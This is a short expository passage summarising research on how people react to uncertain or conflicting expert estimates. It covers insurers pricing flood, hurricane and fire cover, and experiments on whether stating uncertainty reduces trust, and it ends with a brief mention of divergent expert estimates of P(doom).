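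People also respond differently to experts who agree on a range and experts who contradict each other. In *Is imprecise knowledge better than conflicting expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked American insurers to price cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires. The insurers received a well-specified probability, a range that groups of experts agreed on, or a different exact figure from each group. They charged more in the second and third cases than in the first. For floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge more when experts conflicted than when experts agreed on a range, but for fires they charged less. A reader who sees only "1% to 19%" can't tell whether the experts agreed on that range or disagreed with each other, so anyone who publishes a panel's range should say that it comes from disagreement.

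Officials sometimes fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. The topics included immigration and global warming. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. However, those ranges were for measured quantities. Readers might react more strongly to experts whose estimates of P(doom) differ by a factor of a hundred.
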